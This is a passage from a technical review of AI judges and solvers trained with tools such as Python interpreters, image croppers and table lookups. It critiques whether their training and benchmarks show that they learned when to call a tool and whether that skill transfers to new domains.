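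The judge still had to learn what program to write, how to read its output, and when to stop. A learned decision about whether to run code should be easiest to find in the 3,590 items of other reasoning, because code can settle only some of those questions and neither the reward nor the prompt determines whether the judge should run it. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the judge ran code on these or any other items.

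### New prompts or new kinds of task

Xu and colleagues removed any training prompt that shared eight consecutive words with a benchmark. This guards against memorised questions, but most of the benchmarks still test kinds of task that TIR-Judge was trained on. The table gives the 8B judges' verdict accuracy, in percent, when comparing two answers. IFEval, MATH, MBPP-Plus, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are the five parts of the PPE Correctness benchmark.

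| Test set | Closest training data | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | Tulu 3, same kind | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| MATH | MATH itself, other mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | Code | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 63.2 |
| CodeJudgeBench | Code | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
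| IFBench (mixed instructions) | Tulu 3, partly | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Other reasoning | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Other reasoning | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge part | None close | 65.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat part | HelpSteer3 | 78.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| RM-Bench, safety part | Safe-RLHF | 88.6 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

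The largest gains come on instructions, mathematics and code, where the judge had trained on the same kind of task and code can often settle the verdict. On questions that depend on knowledge, the changes are small, and some are losses. This pattern would fit a judge with a good general sense of when to call the interpreter, but also one that had only learned to run code in three domains. No test set in the table clearly separates the two explanations, because that would take problems that code can settle in a domain left out of training.

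Not all of the improvement comes from calling the interpreter. Accuracy on the safety pairs rose by about five points even though the reward discouraged calls on such prompts. On MATH, judges that other groups trained to reason only in text did nearly as well as TIR-Judge, with one 7B model reaching 91.2%. On IFEval, however, the best of the trained text judges, a 70B model, got 67.3%, while TIR-Judge's 4B version got over 83%. That gap is almost certainly due to the interpreter, since language models are bad at counting words and letters.

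Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the two answers. Untrained Qwen3-4B with Python scored 75.7% on RM-Bench with the answers in one order and 66.9% with them swapped. TIR-Judge-Zero at the same size scored 80.8% and 80.6%. The main results use a single order, so a gap of a few points between a trained and an untrained judge may have little to do with tools.

RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, comes closest to testing a domain absent from training. On its factual questions, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B picked the correct answer 64.8% of the time, against 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, a much larger model. On mathematics, TIR-Judge scored 84.1% and Claude 74.9%. A Python interpreter with no access to a reference source can't look up a date or a name, and an 8B model remembers fewer facts, so one should expect a weak factual score from any calling policy.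 The right policy on most of these questions is not to call the interpreter. The accuracy figures don't show whether TIR-Judge did that or ran pointless programs and then guessed. Xu and colleagues also give no RewardBench 2 score for untrained Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether training helped on facts at all. The knowledge part of JudgeBench, which includes that comparison, suggests that training made little difference.

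Xu and colleagues also used TIR-Judge to choose among 16 answers that another model gave to each problem. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, solved 16.7% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with a single answer. Taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to 30.0%, and letting TIR-Judge-Zero 8B choose by comparing pairs raised it to 46.7%. The judge helped less with a stronger solver, Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode, which got 80.0% with a single answer, 86.7% by majority vote and 83.3% with the judge choosing. Xu and colleagues conclude from these and similar results that TIR-Judge transfers readily to diverse tasks, but the tasks were competition mathematics, programming and checkable instructions, all of which it had trained on. The experiment shows that the judge works on answers from models that wrote none of its training data, which is useful for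 deployment but is transfer to new answer-writing models, not to new tasks.

### Instructions that no program can check

Xu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning gave the judge "strong generalization" rests mainly on IFBench. Like the Tulu 3 prompts, IFBench prompts set requirements for an answer, but many of these requirements can't be checked by a program. For example, a user may want an encouraging tone, which a program can't check, as well as a 150-word limit.

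Qwen3-8B judged 61.3% of the pairs correctly in text, but only 52.5% when given Python without training in its use. TIR-Judge-Zero reached 68.9%. TIR-Judge-Distill reached 74.3%, ahead of its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 68.5% with code and 69.3% without. None of the trained text judges exceeded 60.8%. When Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the scores changed by only 1.5 points for Zero and 0.2 for Distill. The untrained judge with Python rose from 52.5% to 57.4%, so Python may have hurt it less than it first appears, but there is little doubt that Python helped after training, on prompts whose requirements differ in part from those in training.

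Before training, Python did far more damage when the judges scored one answer at a time. Qwen3-8B fell from 55.9% to 27.1%, well below the 50% it would have got by giving every answer the same score. The programs probably ran but tested the wrong thing, and the judge accepted their output. Failed programs don't explain the drop, since Xu and colleagues found syntax errors in only 4.95% of cases for the untrained 8B judge. (They found no runtime errors, which is odd because their list of typical failures includes code that refers to undefined variables.) Much of what TIR-Judge learned must have been how to write a sensible check, which should carry over from one set of countable requirements to another.

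It is harder to say whether the judge learned *when* to write a program, because Xu and colleagues do not report IFBench results separately for requirements that a program can check and requirements that it can't. Prompts often contain both, so a judge could improve a lot by counting words more accurately and do no better on tone. The gain also looks less dependent on a learned policy when compared with AgentRM, a system that Peng and colleagues designed by hand. AgentRM uses Qwen3-8B with tools plus a separate 8B reward model, without any training in calling tools. It got 67.0% on IFBench, two points below TIR-Judge-Zero.

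Xu and colleagues print one IFBench episode, and in it the judge fails. The prompt asks how to learn AI from online courses, in a light-hearted and encouraging tone and exactly 150 words. The answer must be a numbered list whose items each begin with a capital letter and end with a period, and it must include the word "AI" at least three times. TIR-Judge-Zero listed three checks, on the length, the list and the word "AI", but never mentioned the tone. It wrote one program for all three checks. The program looked for a number followed by a capital letter, but the items in the answer began with two asterisks, the usual way to mark bold text, so it found none of the seven list items. The judge accepted this result and gave the answer 1 out of 10.

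Xu and colleagues observe that counting the items by reading them would have been simpler and more reliable, and that the judge failed to recognise this. A judge that had learned when code helps should have recognised it, but training gave TIR-Judge little reason to learn this. Nearly all of its instruction-following items had requirements that a program could check, and a working program carried no penalty. The judge's plan also resembles Themis's response on supply-side economics, which confirmed a definition the user hadn't asked for. Xu and colleagues chose this episode to illustrate failures, so it can't show how often the judge makes this mistake.

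### Training on one kind of task at a time

The paper's most direct test of domain shift varies the training data. Xu and colleagues trained four more judges, each on one part of the data: instruction following, code, reasoning, or helpfulness and safety. They tested these judges and the full TIR-Judge-Zero 8B on the five parts of PPE Correctness and on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench. Most of the 28 pairings of a single-domain judge with a test set cross from one domain to another. Li and colleagues could have run this kind of experiment on Themis but did not.

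The results appear only in a bar chart without numbers, accompanied by three sentences of text. Judges trained on chat alone or on reasoning alone transferred poorly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a shortage of prompts that call for tools. They report that mixing tasks with and without tool use improved generalisation, but they do not comment on the judges trained only on instructions or only on code.

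The chat-trained judge's failure to count words for IFEval is weak evidence about transfer. If the no-call rule was in force, every call the judge made in training cut its reward for a correct verdict by nine tenths, so no prompt let a call earn full credit. Xu and colleagues' reward would then have trained the judge not to call, which would explain the later failure.

Poor transfer from reasoning is more interesting, because calls on reasoning prompts carried no such penalty. A judge that had learned to run code whenever its own reasoning was unreliable should also have run it on IFEval, where Qwen3's own reasoning is barely better than guessing. Evidently it either ran no code or wrote bad code, and accuracy alone can't show which. If scarcity explains the poor transfer, the judge more likely ran no code. But scarcity is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' other finding that the interpreter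 raises accuracy on reasoning, since a judge would have to call it fairly often to benefit. They could both be true if the reasoning data in this experiment did not include mathematics. The paper doesn't specify whether it did, and it classifies UltraInteract as reasoning in one place and as code in another.

Some of the single-domain judges' weakness may also come from having less training data, whatever its domain. The full mixture has 26,361 items, while the helpfulness and safety part has 5,000 and the instruction part only 3,263. Xu and colleagues do not mention giving the single-domain judges equal amounts of training.

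With those caveats, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a judge trained on one domain learns a general calling skill that transfers to others. It doesn't show that training on the mixture produces such a skill either. Each of the seven test sets has a counterpart in the mixture, so the full judge's better "generalization" may just be wider coverage. Leaving one domain out of the mixture would have been a fairer test. For example, a judge trained on mathematics, code and chat could have learned both when to call the interpreter and when not to, and testing it on IFEval would have shown whether it could work out for itself that word counts are worth checking.

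### The same training with code switched off

To measure what the interpreter contributes, Xu and colleagues trained a second judge on the same data with code execution disabled. Both judges had only one round of reinforcement learning, so neither is the finished TIR-Judge. The paper again shows the results in a bar chart without exact values. The judge with Python did consistently better on reasoning and instruction following, while the one without it did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

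This is good evidence that the interpreter helps in the domains where one would expect it to, but weaker evidence about the judge's decisions to call it. The judge without Python had a whole training run to improve its reasoning in text, so the comparison measures the combined value of having the tool during training and testing. Rerunning each item with Python removed from the trained judge would show which verdicts depended on a call.

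The small loss on chat and safety has several possible explanations. The judge may have kept calling the interpreter on some of these prompts despite the reward, and irrelevant output may have affected its judgments. Training may have improved its coding at the expense of learning what people like in a conversation. Or the difference may be noise, which is plausible because the bars differ only slightly. If the chat and safety prompts came from the templates that do not mention Python, needless calls are an unlikely cause. Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that mixing the two kinds of prompt keeps performance robust without sacrificing much where tools are unnecessary, and the accuracy supports that. Counting the programs run on the RM-Bench chat pairs would show how much of the robustness came from not calling the interpreter.

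## Judges trained with image, document and table tools

TIR-Judge could run only Python. Judges of pictures, scanned documents and large tables need other tools, such as tools that enlarge part of an image or look up a table cell. Of these judges, ARM-Thinker offers the best evidence about transfer. Its developers tested the trained judge with its tools switched off, left one family of tools out of reinforcement learning, and tried the judge on prompts without pictures.

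### What ARM-Thinker trained on

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, and gives it three kinds of tools. The first crops and enlarges a region of an image. The second fetches pages from a long document, either by page number or by searching for the pages that best match a query. The third is a set of 19 text checkers, each of which returns "True" or "False" for one kind of requirement, such as a word count within a given range. *VR-Thinker*, a reward model for image and video generators, also fetches visual evidence while it judges, so the opening prompt doesn't have to include every frame.

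Ding and colleagues first trained ARM-Thinker by imitation on about 40,000 ordinary questions about pictures, plus about 4,000 items for the zoom tool, 1,000 for the document tools and 1,000 for the checkers. Stronger models wrote transcripts with tool calls for the tool items, and Ding and colleagues discarded those without a successful call. They then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 zoom items and 4,000 document items. They write that the judge acquired its tool use purely through reward, without curated demonstrations, but the imitation stage included thousands of demonstrations of tool use.

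Filtering also removed every item that the starting model got right in all five attempts. An item that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of removal, while one that it gets right half the time has only a 3% chance. Like the skipped updates in TIR-Judge's training, this filter discards the items that could teach a judge to do without a tool.

### A bonus for calling

The reward had two stages. In the first, an attempt earned credit for the right format and for making any tool call, even if the verdict was wrong. In the second, leaving aside the credit for format, the reward was

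$$R = \begin{cases} R_a + R_{\text{succ}} & \text{if the verdict was right and a call succeeded,} \\ R_a & \text{if the verdict was right and no call succeeded,} \\ R_{\text{try}} & \text{if the verdict was wrong but the judge had made a call.} \end{cases}$$

With $p_0$ and $p_1$ as before, and assuming that every call succeeds, the judge's expected reward is $p_0 R_a$ without a call and $p_1(R_a + R_{\text{succ}}) + (1 - p_1)R_{\text{try}}$ with one. A call therefore raises the expected reward even if accuracy stays the same. For example, with the invented values $R_a = 1$, $R_{\text{succ}} = 0.2$ and $R_{\text{try}} = 0.1$, a judge that is right 90% of the time with or without the tool has an expected reward of 0.90 if it makes no call and 1.09 if it makes one. Calling gives the higher expected reward unless it lowers accuracy below about 73%.

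Ding and colleagues describe $R_{\text{succ}}$ as credit for tool use that contributes directly to a correct verdict, but the formula only requires a successful call and a correct verdict. Unlike TIR-Judge's reward, $R_{\text{succ}}$ favours tool calls on every kind of prompt.

Ding and colleagues compared three rewards during training to see what the bonuses did. A reward for accuracy and format alone led to about 0.7 calls per item and 77.5% accuracy. Adding a constant bonus for calling tools raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. ARM-Thinker's own reward led to about 1.12 calls and the highest accuracy. With this reward, call frequency levelled off and then fell slightly, which Ding and colleagues take as the key evidence that the judge had learned to call tools based on how useful they were.

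This is weak evidence. The two rewards with bonuses differ by about three calls per hundred items, and all the reinforcement learning items came from tasks chosen because they need a tool. A judge that made one call on every item, and a second on 12% of them, would also average 1.12. The run without a bonus may be more informative, since the judge had no reason to call except accuracy. That judge made about 0.4 fewer calls per item than the others and scored only about a point lower than the one trained with the constant bonus. If it mostly skipped calls on items it could judge unaided, it had learned something close to the expected-gain rule, but an average over all items can't show which calls it skipped.

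### The same judge with its tools switched off

Ding and colleagues also tested the trained judge with tool calls disabled, a control missing from the Themis and TIR-Judge papers. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARMBench-VL is their own benchmark of 1,499 judging tasks. On V* and HRBench, the model acts as a solver rather than a judge and answers questions about small details in pictures.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tools off | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tools on | ARM-Thinker, tools off | ARM-Thinker, tools on |
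|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V* | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HRBench, 4K images | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HRBench, 8K images | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

Training raised ARM-Thinker's accuracy on ARMBench-VL by 18.5 points, and 13.1 of those points remained when the judge had no tools. The tools added the other 5.4 points, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 9, so most of the improvement came from judging better in general. Most of the paper's headline gains are measured against ARM-Thinker's starting model, so attributing them entirely to the tools would greatly overstate the tools' effect.

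The tools made the untrained model worse, by 25 points on V*. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely calling tools without training, but then it should score about the same with tools as without. Either it called them and misused the results, or the longer prompt describing the tools lowered its score. As with untrained Qwen3-8B and Python, much of the benefit of training came from learning to use a tool without being misled by it.

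### Instruction checkers that reinforcement learning left out

The closest thing to a test of an unseen tool comes from the 19 text checkers. Ding and colleagues left them out of reinforcement learning because they considered such tasks abundant rather than difficult, with the main challenge being to choose the right tool. They report that the judge's skill with tools generalised naturally to these tasks anyway. ARMBench-VL has one part for each family of tools, so the parts can be set against the amount of training behind them:

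| Part of ARMBench-VL | Test items | Imitation items | Reinforcement learning items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail in images | 550 | about 4,000 | about 20,000 | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Long documents | 460 | about 1,000 | about 4,000 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Checkable instructions | 489 | about 1,000 | 0 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |

The largest gain, 28.4 points, is on the instructions, but it doesn't show transfer to unseen tools because the judge had already seen the checkers. It had imitated about 1,000 items from MM-IFEngine, the project whose checking scheme the 19 checkers follow, and the test items come from MM-IFEval. Ding and colleagues withheld only further practice with the checkers.

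The paper could have shown transfer by testing the judge after imitation and again after reinforcement learning. If the judge already scored 74% on instructions before reinforcement learning, nothing had transferred from the zoom and document tasks, but if it rose to that score from 60%, practice with two families of tools had improved its use of the third. The paper doesn't report the earlier score. The figures do suggest that the judge kept its skill with the checkers through 24,000 items that gave it no occasion to use them, provided that the 73.8% depends on the checkers. The results with tools off don't settle whether it does, because they cover the whole benchmark.

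The gain could also be so large for a simpler reason. Each of these test items has one answer and one requirement, and the judge must say whether the answer meets it. In one example, the user wants a story of 120 to 150 words. The judge has to pick the word-count checker, fill in the two numbers, and repeat the "True" or "False" that comes back. A cropped image or a fetched page still needs careful reading, and the document results suggest that ARM-Thinker often read them wrongly. Its accuracy on the 460 document items was 52.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 57%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. Ding and colleagues name long documents among the areas with the largest gains, but the gain there is the smallest of the three.

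Ding and colleagues did not test their claim that ARM-Thinker's design extends seamlessly to new tools. They could have trained on 15 of the 19 checkers and tested on the other four, which would have taken little extra work because every tool is specified in one common format, with a name and a list of parameters. Some checkers may hardly have appeared in training, since about 1,000 imitation items were spread over all 19. Sorting the existing test results by how often the judge had practised each checker would be a start.

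### Judging text with image tools

ARM-Thinker faced a domain shift when Ding and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2, which contains only text, because all its training items included pictures or scanned pages. It picked the better answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the starting model. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size without tools, got 58.9%, so ARM-Thinker's score is respectable for a small model but not exceptional. With no image to crop and no document to search, only the text checkers could have helped, and only on prompts with countable requirements. Most of the 12.5-point gain must therefore come from a general improvement in comparing answers, which carried over from pictures to text.

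RewardBench 2 would also have been a good test of whether the judge can decide not to call a tool. On nearly every item, two of the three families of tools are useless. A judge with a general skill would ignore them, while one that had learned to make about one call per item might try to crop an image that doesn't exist. Ding and colleagues don't report how many calls the judge made on this benchmark or whether it had its tools available.

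On VL-RewardBench, which uses pictures, ARM-Thinker scored 67.8%, up from 50.1%. This is weaker evidence of transfer because its training included 40,000 ordinary picture questions similar to those in the benchmark. UnifiedReward-7B, a reward model without tools, scored 66.1%. You et al. compiled scores on three preference benchmarks for five judges that run their own checks, and also found uneven gains. They argue for benchmarks that measure how reliably a judge seeks evidence.

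Text-only judging was a held-out domain for ARM-Thinker, but its tools were of little use there. Ding and colleagues held out no tools and did not test whether the model would choose not to call one.

### TaTToo: a rule for calling written into the data

*TaTToo* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) trains a process reward model, which marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, to check solutions to questions about tables. The model is built on Qwen3-8B and has tools for running calculations in Python or SQL and for looking up rows, columns and cells. Ordinary verifiers are poor at this job. When Zou and colleagues replaced the part of a table that a solver had retrieved with a random part of the same table, a 72-billion-parameter verifier trained on mathematics gave almost the same scores.

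The training data came from strong models' answers to questions about tables. Language models explained whether each step was right, and any calculation or lookup in an explanation was replaced with a tool call and its result. The 60,000 or so training items therefore follow a fixed rule of calling a tool for every calculation and lookup. Steps of pure reasoning contain neither, so this judge, unlike Themis, probably saw many steps with no tool call. But the rule depends on the kind of step, not on whether the judge would have got it right without a tool.

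Reinforcement learning then strengthened the rule. For each step, the judge received a reward of 1 for the right label, reduced if it had given that label a low probability, and another 1 if its explanation correctly used a tool's output. Using a tool well therefore added as much reward as judging correctly, and the reward did not penalize tool calls. On a sample of 500 transcripts, the share that used tools rose by 26.3% after this stage. In one example, the judge had to check the sum of 13 lift capacities. Before reinforcement learning, it added them up in text, got 16,920, and rejected a correct step. Afterwards, it ran a short program, got 22,460, and accepted the step. An expected-gain rule would also call the tool here, and the example does not show whether the judge would run a program to add two single-digit numbers.

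Zou and colleagues tested the judge by having it choose among 32 answers from a 14-billion-parameter solver. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the judge chose a correct answer.

| Test set | Closest training data | Most common answer | Best other verifier | TaTToo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableBench, numerical reasoning | TableInstruct, from the same project | 66.5 | 75.3 | 78.1 |
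| TableBench, fact checking | TableInstruct | 77.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| TableBench, data analysis | TableInstruct | 26.1 | 32.4 | 34.3 |
| WTQ, questions on Wikipedia tables | WTQ itself, other tables | 67.0 | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| MMQA, questions that span several tables | No source in common | 20.1 | 28.6 | 30.5 |

Of these benchmarks, only MMQA is absent from the list of training sources. Its questions require combining two or three linked tables, which is harder than reading one. TaTToo leads the next best verifier on MMQA by 1.9 points, about the same margin as on WTQ and two of the three TableBench tasks, so its advantage does not seem to depend on having trained on the same data set. MMQA is a mild shift, though, since the judge still checks sums and lookups in tables with the tools it trained on, and the rule it learned works just as well.

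It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the tools. The other verifiers in the comparison were mostly general or mathematical ones, with no training on tables. When Zou and colleagues retrained the judge without the bonus for using tool output, its accuracy on the three TableBench tasks fell by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, which put it behind the best other verifier on all three. So the bonus was useful, and the calls probably were too. But the retrained judge still had its tools, and the experiment did not include MMQA, the one unfamiliar data set, so it does not show what the tools contributed there. Zou and colleagues also did not test the judge on a tool left out of its training, or test whether it avoids unnecessary calls.

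### TIM-PRM: questions about a picture

The judge in *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also checks solutions step by step, here for mathematics problems that include a picture. It can send questions about the picture to a tool. For each step, it first decides in a written plan whether it needs to look at the picture, use outside knowledge or check the logic. It then makes the tool call, analyses the reply and gives its verdict. A larger model wrote the training transcripts, and Kuang and colleagues kept those whose verdicts agreed with confident labels from a separate search procedure.

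The judge was also trained to avoid leading questions. If a step claims that a graph is a parabola, a model asked "Is the graph a parabola?" tends to agree. The judge instead asks what shape the graph has and compares the reply with the claim. This affects only the arguments of a call, but it may be the part of the policy most likely to transfer, because avoiding leading questions would help with any picture and with other tools.

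VisualProcessBench combines steps from five sets of picture problems and averages how well a judge identifies correct steps and incorrect ones. The 8-billion-parameter TIM-PRM scored 61.7, only slightly above the 61.1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. On one of the five sets, MathVision, TIM-PRM did worse, with 58.3 against 61.7. A 2-billion-parameter version gained much more, scoring 60.3 against 51.1 for the ordinary model of its size. One possible explanation is that the larger model could already see most of the information the tool provides.

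VisualProcessBench tests the judge on the same kind of task it was trained on, picture-based mathematics, with the same tool, so the scores do not show how it would do in a new domain or with a new tool. They also measure only the verdicts, not whether the judge skipped the right tool calls. However, this judge would be easier to study than most because each of its written plans gives a reason for checking or not checking.

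Kuang and colleagues examined 57 mistakes by an earlier verifier by hand. In 20 of them, the verifier missed that a step misdescribed the picture, which a question about the picture could fix. In another 19, it gave a low score to the opening step of a solution, which often just restates the problem. A judge with a general sense of when to check would rarely call the tool on a first step that repeats the text of the question, but would often call it on one that describes the diagram. Counting TIM-PRM's calls on these two kinds of first step would show whether it has this skill or just asks about the picture at every step.

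## Solvers trained with tools on one kind of task and tested on others

Of the cases above, only TIR-Judge's single-domain runs trained a judge with a tool in one domain and tested it in another where the tool would have helped. Researchers have run more such tests on solvers, and some have also counted the solvers' tool calls. These results are the closest evidence available for judges, because solvers also call a tool, read the result and continue reasoning, and developers train many of them with similar reinforcement learning.

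### How far the comparison with judges goes

A solver has to produce an answer, while a judge only has to find errors in one, which is sometimes easier. For example, solving a cubic equation on a computer takes a numerical method, but checking a proposed solution takes a single substitution. A judge could therefore benefit from a code interpreter even if it writes worse programs than a solver does.

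The judge's training signal is weaker, though, because a judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck. As an example with invented figures, suppose that half of a model's tool calls are useful, and that the model is right 95% of the time after a useful call. After a useless call, a solver gets a hard competition problem right 5% of the time, while a judge is right 50% of the time. Useless calls then make up 5% of the solver's rewarded calls but 34% of the judge's. Training still favours useful calls in both cases, but the judge needs many more attempts to learn the difference.

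Judges also see many items with no checkable fact, such as requests for personal advice. Mathematics training sets contain only problems with known answers, so solvers trained on them never learn to skip the tool when a question has no exact answer. Moving from mathematics to physics is therefore an easier test for a solver than moving from mathematics to conversation would be for a judge.

For these reasons, failures in solvers are stronger evidence about judges than successes are. If solvers learn a crude habit despite a clearer signal, judges trained the same way probably will too, but judges might not learn a general skill even if solvers do.

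### From mathematics to other subjects

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, gave solvers a Python interpreter, trained them only on mathematics problems, and tested them on other subjects. They used versions of Qwen2.5, an older family from Alibaba, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The solvers learned by reinforcement learning without recorded transcripts, and could make up to five rounds of calls per problem at first and ten later. The reward was

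$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a valid tool call, 0 for a call with minor faults and −1 for an unusable one. The solver submits its answer by calling a function named "answer", so it can make a valid call without running any Python. A needless program cost it nothing.

The tests that went beyond mathematics were WebInstruct, TheoremQA and GPQA. WebInstruct covers physics, biology, business and philosophy as well as mathematics, and TheoremQA has questions that require applying theorems from mathematics and science. The table gives accuracy in percent.

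| Test set | 7B, text only | 7B, Python but no training | 7B, trained | 32B, text only | 32B, Python but no training | 32B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 50.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 71.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51.9 | 18.0 | 86.0 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 93.8 |
| WebInstruct (mixed subjects) | 60.4 | 52.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 82.3 |
| TheoremQA (theorems) | 41.4 | 35.2 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
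| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |

The trained solvers beat their starting models on every test, so training on mathematics clearly helped on other subjects too. The gains shrink as questions depend more on knowledge and less on calculation. The 7B solver's gain over text alone is 47 points on AIME, 13 on WebInstruct and 3 on GPQA. The GPQA gain is about six of the 198 questions in the subset that Chen and colleagues used. Having Python lowered untrained models' accuracy on all three tests outside mathematics, as it often did for untrained judges.

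Chen and colleagues conclude that the solver learned abstract strategies for using tools. They did not train a solver on the same problems without Python, so the gain could instead come from better reasoning. Some of it may also come from learning to write valid calls and mark the final answer, which would raise scores in every subject. The untrained 32B model scored lower on MATH-500 than the untrained 7B model, which suggests that the untrained models were losing marks for something other than mathematics, such as not giving the final answer in the expected form. In the run that started from a base model (one not trained to follow instructions), the share of correctly formatted output rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

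The results of removing parts of the training method also suggest that form is important. Without the two-part reward, the 7B solver scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, almost exactly the untrained model's score in text, yet it still reached 37.5% on AIME 2024. The gain on mathematics therefore largely survived, while the gain on mixed subjects disappeared. The 32B solver showed the same pattern. However, three 7B solvers from other groups, which also learned to use code on mathematics but without Chen and colleagues' method, scored between 65.7% and 70.7% on WebInstruct, which is hard to reconcile with this pattern.

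There is little evidence on how often the solver called its tool outside mathematics. Chen and colleagues plotted interaction turns in five WebInstruct subjects, including philosophy and biology, and the number rose after training in all five. They interpret this as a sign that a pattern of tool use had transferred. A pattern did transfer, but a habit of running code on every question would produce the same trend. Turns are also only a rough count of programs, because they can include the call that submits the answer. Chen and colleagues argue that a solver should learn to recognise when a tool is necessary, since this need exists in every domain, but the reward does not measure whether a tool was necessary.

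One of the published transcripts shows how a calling pattern can transfer without the subject knowledge it needs. The solver was given the pressures of three gases in torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060, and had to find the pressure of nitric oxide at equilibrium. It ran one program to find which way the reaction would go, another to solve a cubic equation, and a third to put the solution back into the equation. The third program returned 0.060, and the solver reported its answer of 37.2 torr as correct. But equilibrium constants like this one conventionally assume pressures in atmospheres or bars, so the equation was wrong, and the check missed the error because it used the same equation. After conversion to atmospheres, the reaction runs the other way and the answer is about 265 torr.

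A judge given the answer of 37.2 torr would need only the last of the three programs. If the judge made the same mistake about units, that program would confirm a wrong answer.

### Which mathematics problems benefit from code

Even within mathematics, code helps more on some types of problem than on others. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a code interpreter on 38,000 problems, then compared its accuracy by type of problem. Code gave substantial gains on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and reinforcement learning increased them. The gain on geometry was marginal and stayed much smaller than the others after training. Bai and colleagues explain that geometry problems depend on setting up the right figure and relations, and a program can't correct a solution that starts from the wrong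 ones. They present the gains in charts, and the two test sets have only 30 and 100 problems across all four types, so the ranking of the other three types is uncertain.

A solver that followed the expected-gain rule would thus run fewer programs on geometry if running them carried a penalty. Bai and colleagues' training had no such penalty. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the share of responses containing code rose from above 85% early in training to nearly 100%, so the solver wrote code for almost every problem, including geometry. That was reasonable under its reward, since even a marginal gain justifies a call that carries no penalty, but it means training never taught the solver to distinguish problems that benefit from code from those that don't. For a judge, "mathematics" is likewise too broad a category to predict whether code will help.

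Bai and colleagues also took the interpreter away from their trained solver, and its accuracy fell sharply, whereas ARM-Thinker kept most of its improvement without tools. This may be partly because competition problems need exact calculation more than ARM-Thinker's picture questions do. But the drop overstates the tool's contribution, because the solver wrote code on nearly every training problem and had little practice without it. Three 7B solvers from other groups, trained on text alone, scored between 75.4% and 81.2% on MATH500, compared with 86.4% for Bai and colleagues' solver with code. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the text-only solvers scored between 18.3% and 31.3%, compared with 42.3% for the solver with code.

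Bai and colleagues found that 39.4% of 345 correct responses to AIME problems contained at least one program that did not run, while 36.0% of 615 incorrect responses contained only programs that ran. An error message can prompt a solver to revise its work, but a program that runs and calculates the wrong thing appears to confirm the solver's answer. This raises a question about how developers should reward judges, since TIR-Judge's penalty for failed code may have discouraged it from trying a check and then repairing it.

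### From customer support to other software

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger solver on longer tasks. CoreCraft is a simulated online shop for computer parts, built by the data company Surge AI. It has more than 2,500 entries covering customers, orders, products and policies, which the solver accesses through 23 tools. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass over 1,000 customer-support tasks. For each task, a language model checked the solver's final response against a list of criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. The reward again included no penalty for tool calls.

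On 150 CoreCraft tasks held out of training, the share that met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Mehta and colleagues then ran the solver on benchmarks from outside CoreCraft:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Writing one correct function call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Writing several correct calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
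| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks with 604 tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most demanding of these tests because its tasks include running servers and grading coursework, and most of its tools are also unfamiliar to the solver. τ²-Bench Retail is close to the training domain. BFCL comes closest to testing only the form of a call. The solver gained about nine of 200 cases on parallel calls, with a rough 95% interval from just below zero to about 9 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples. The solver already wrote more than 90% of calls correctly before training, so it had little left to learn there.

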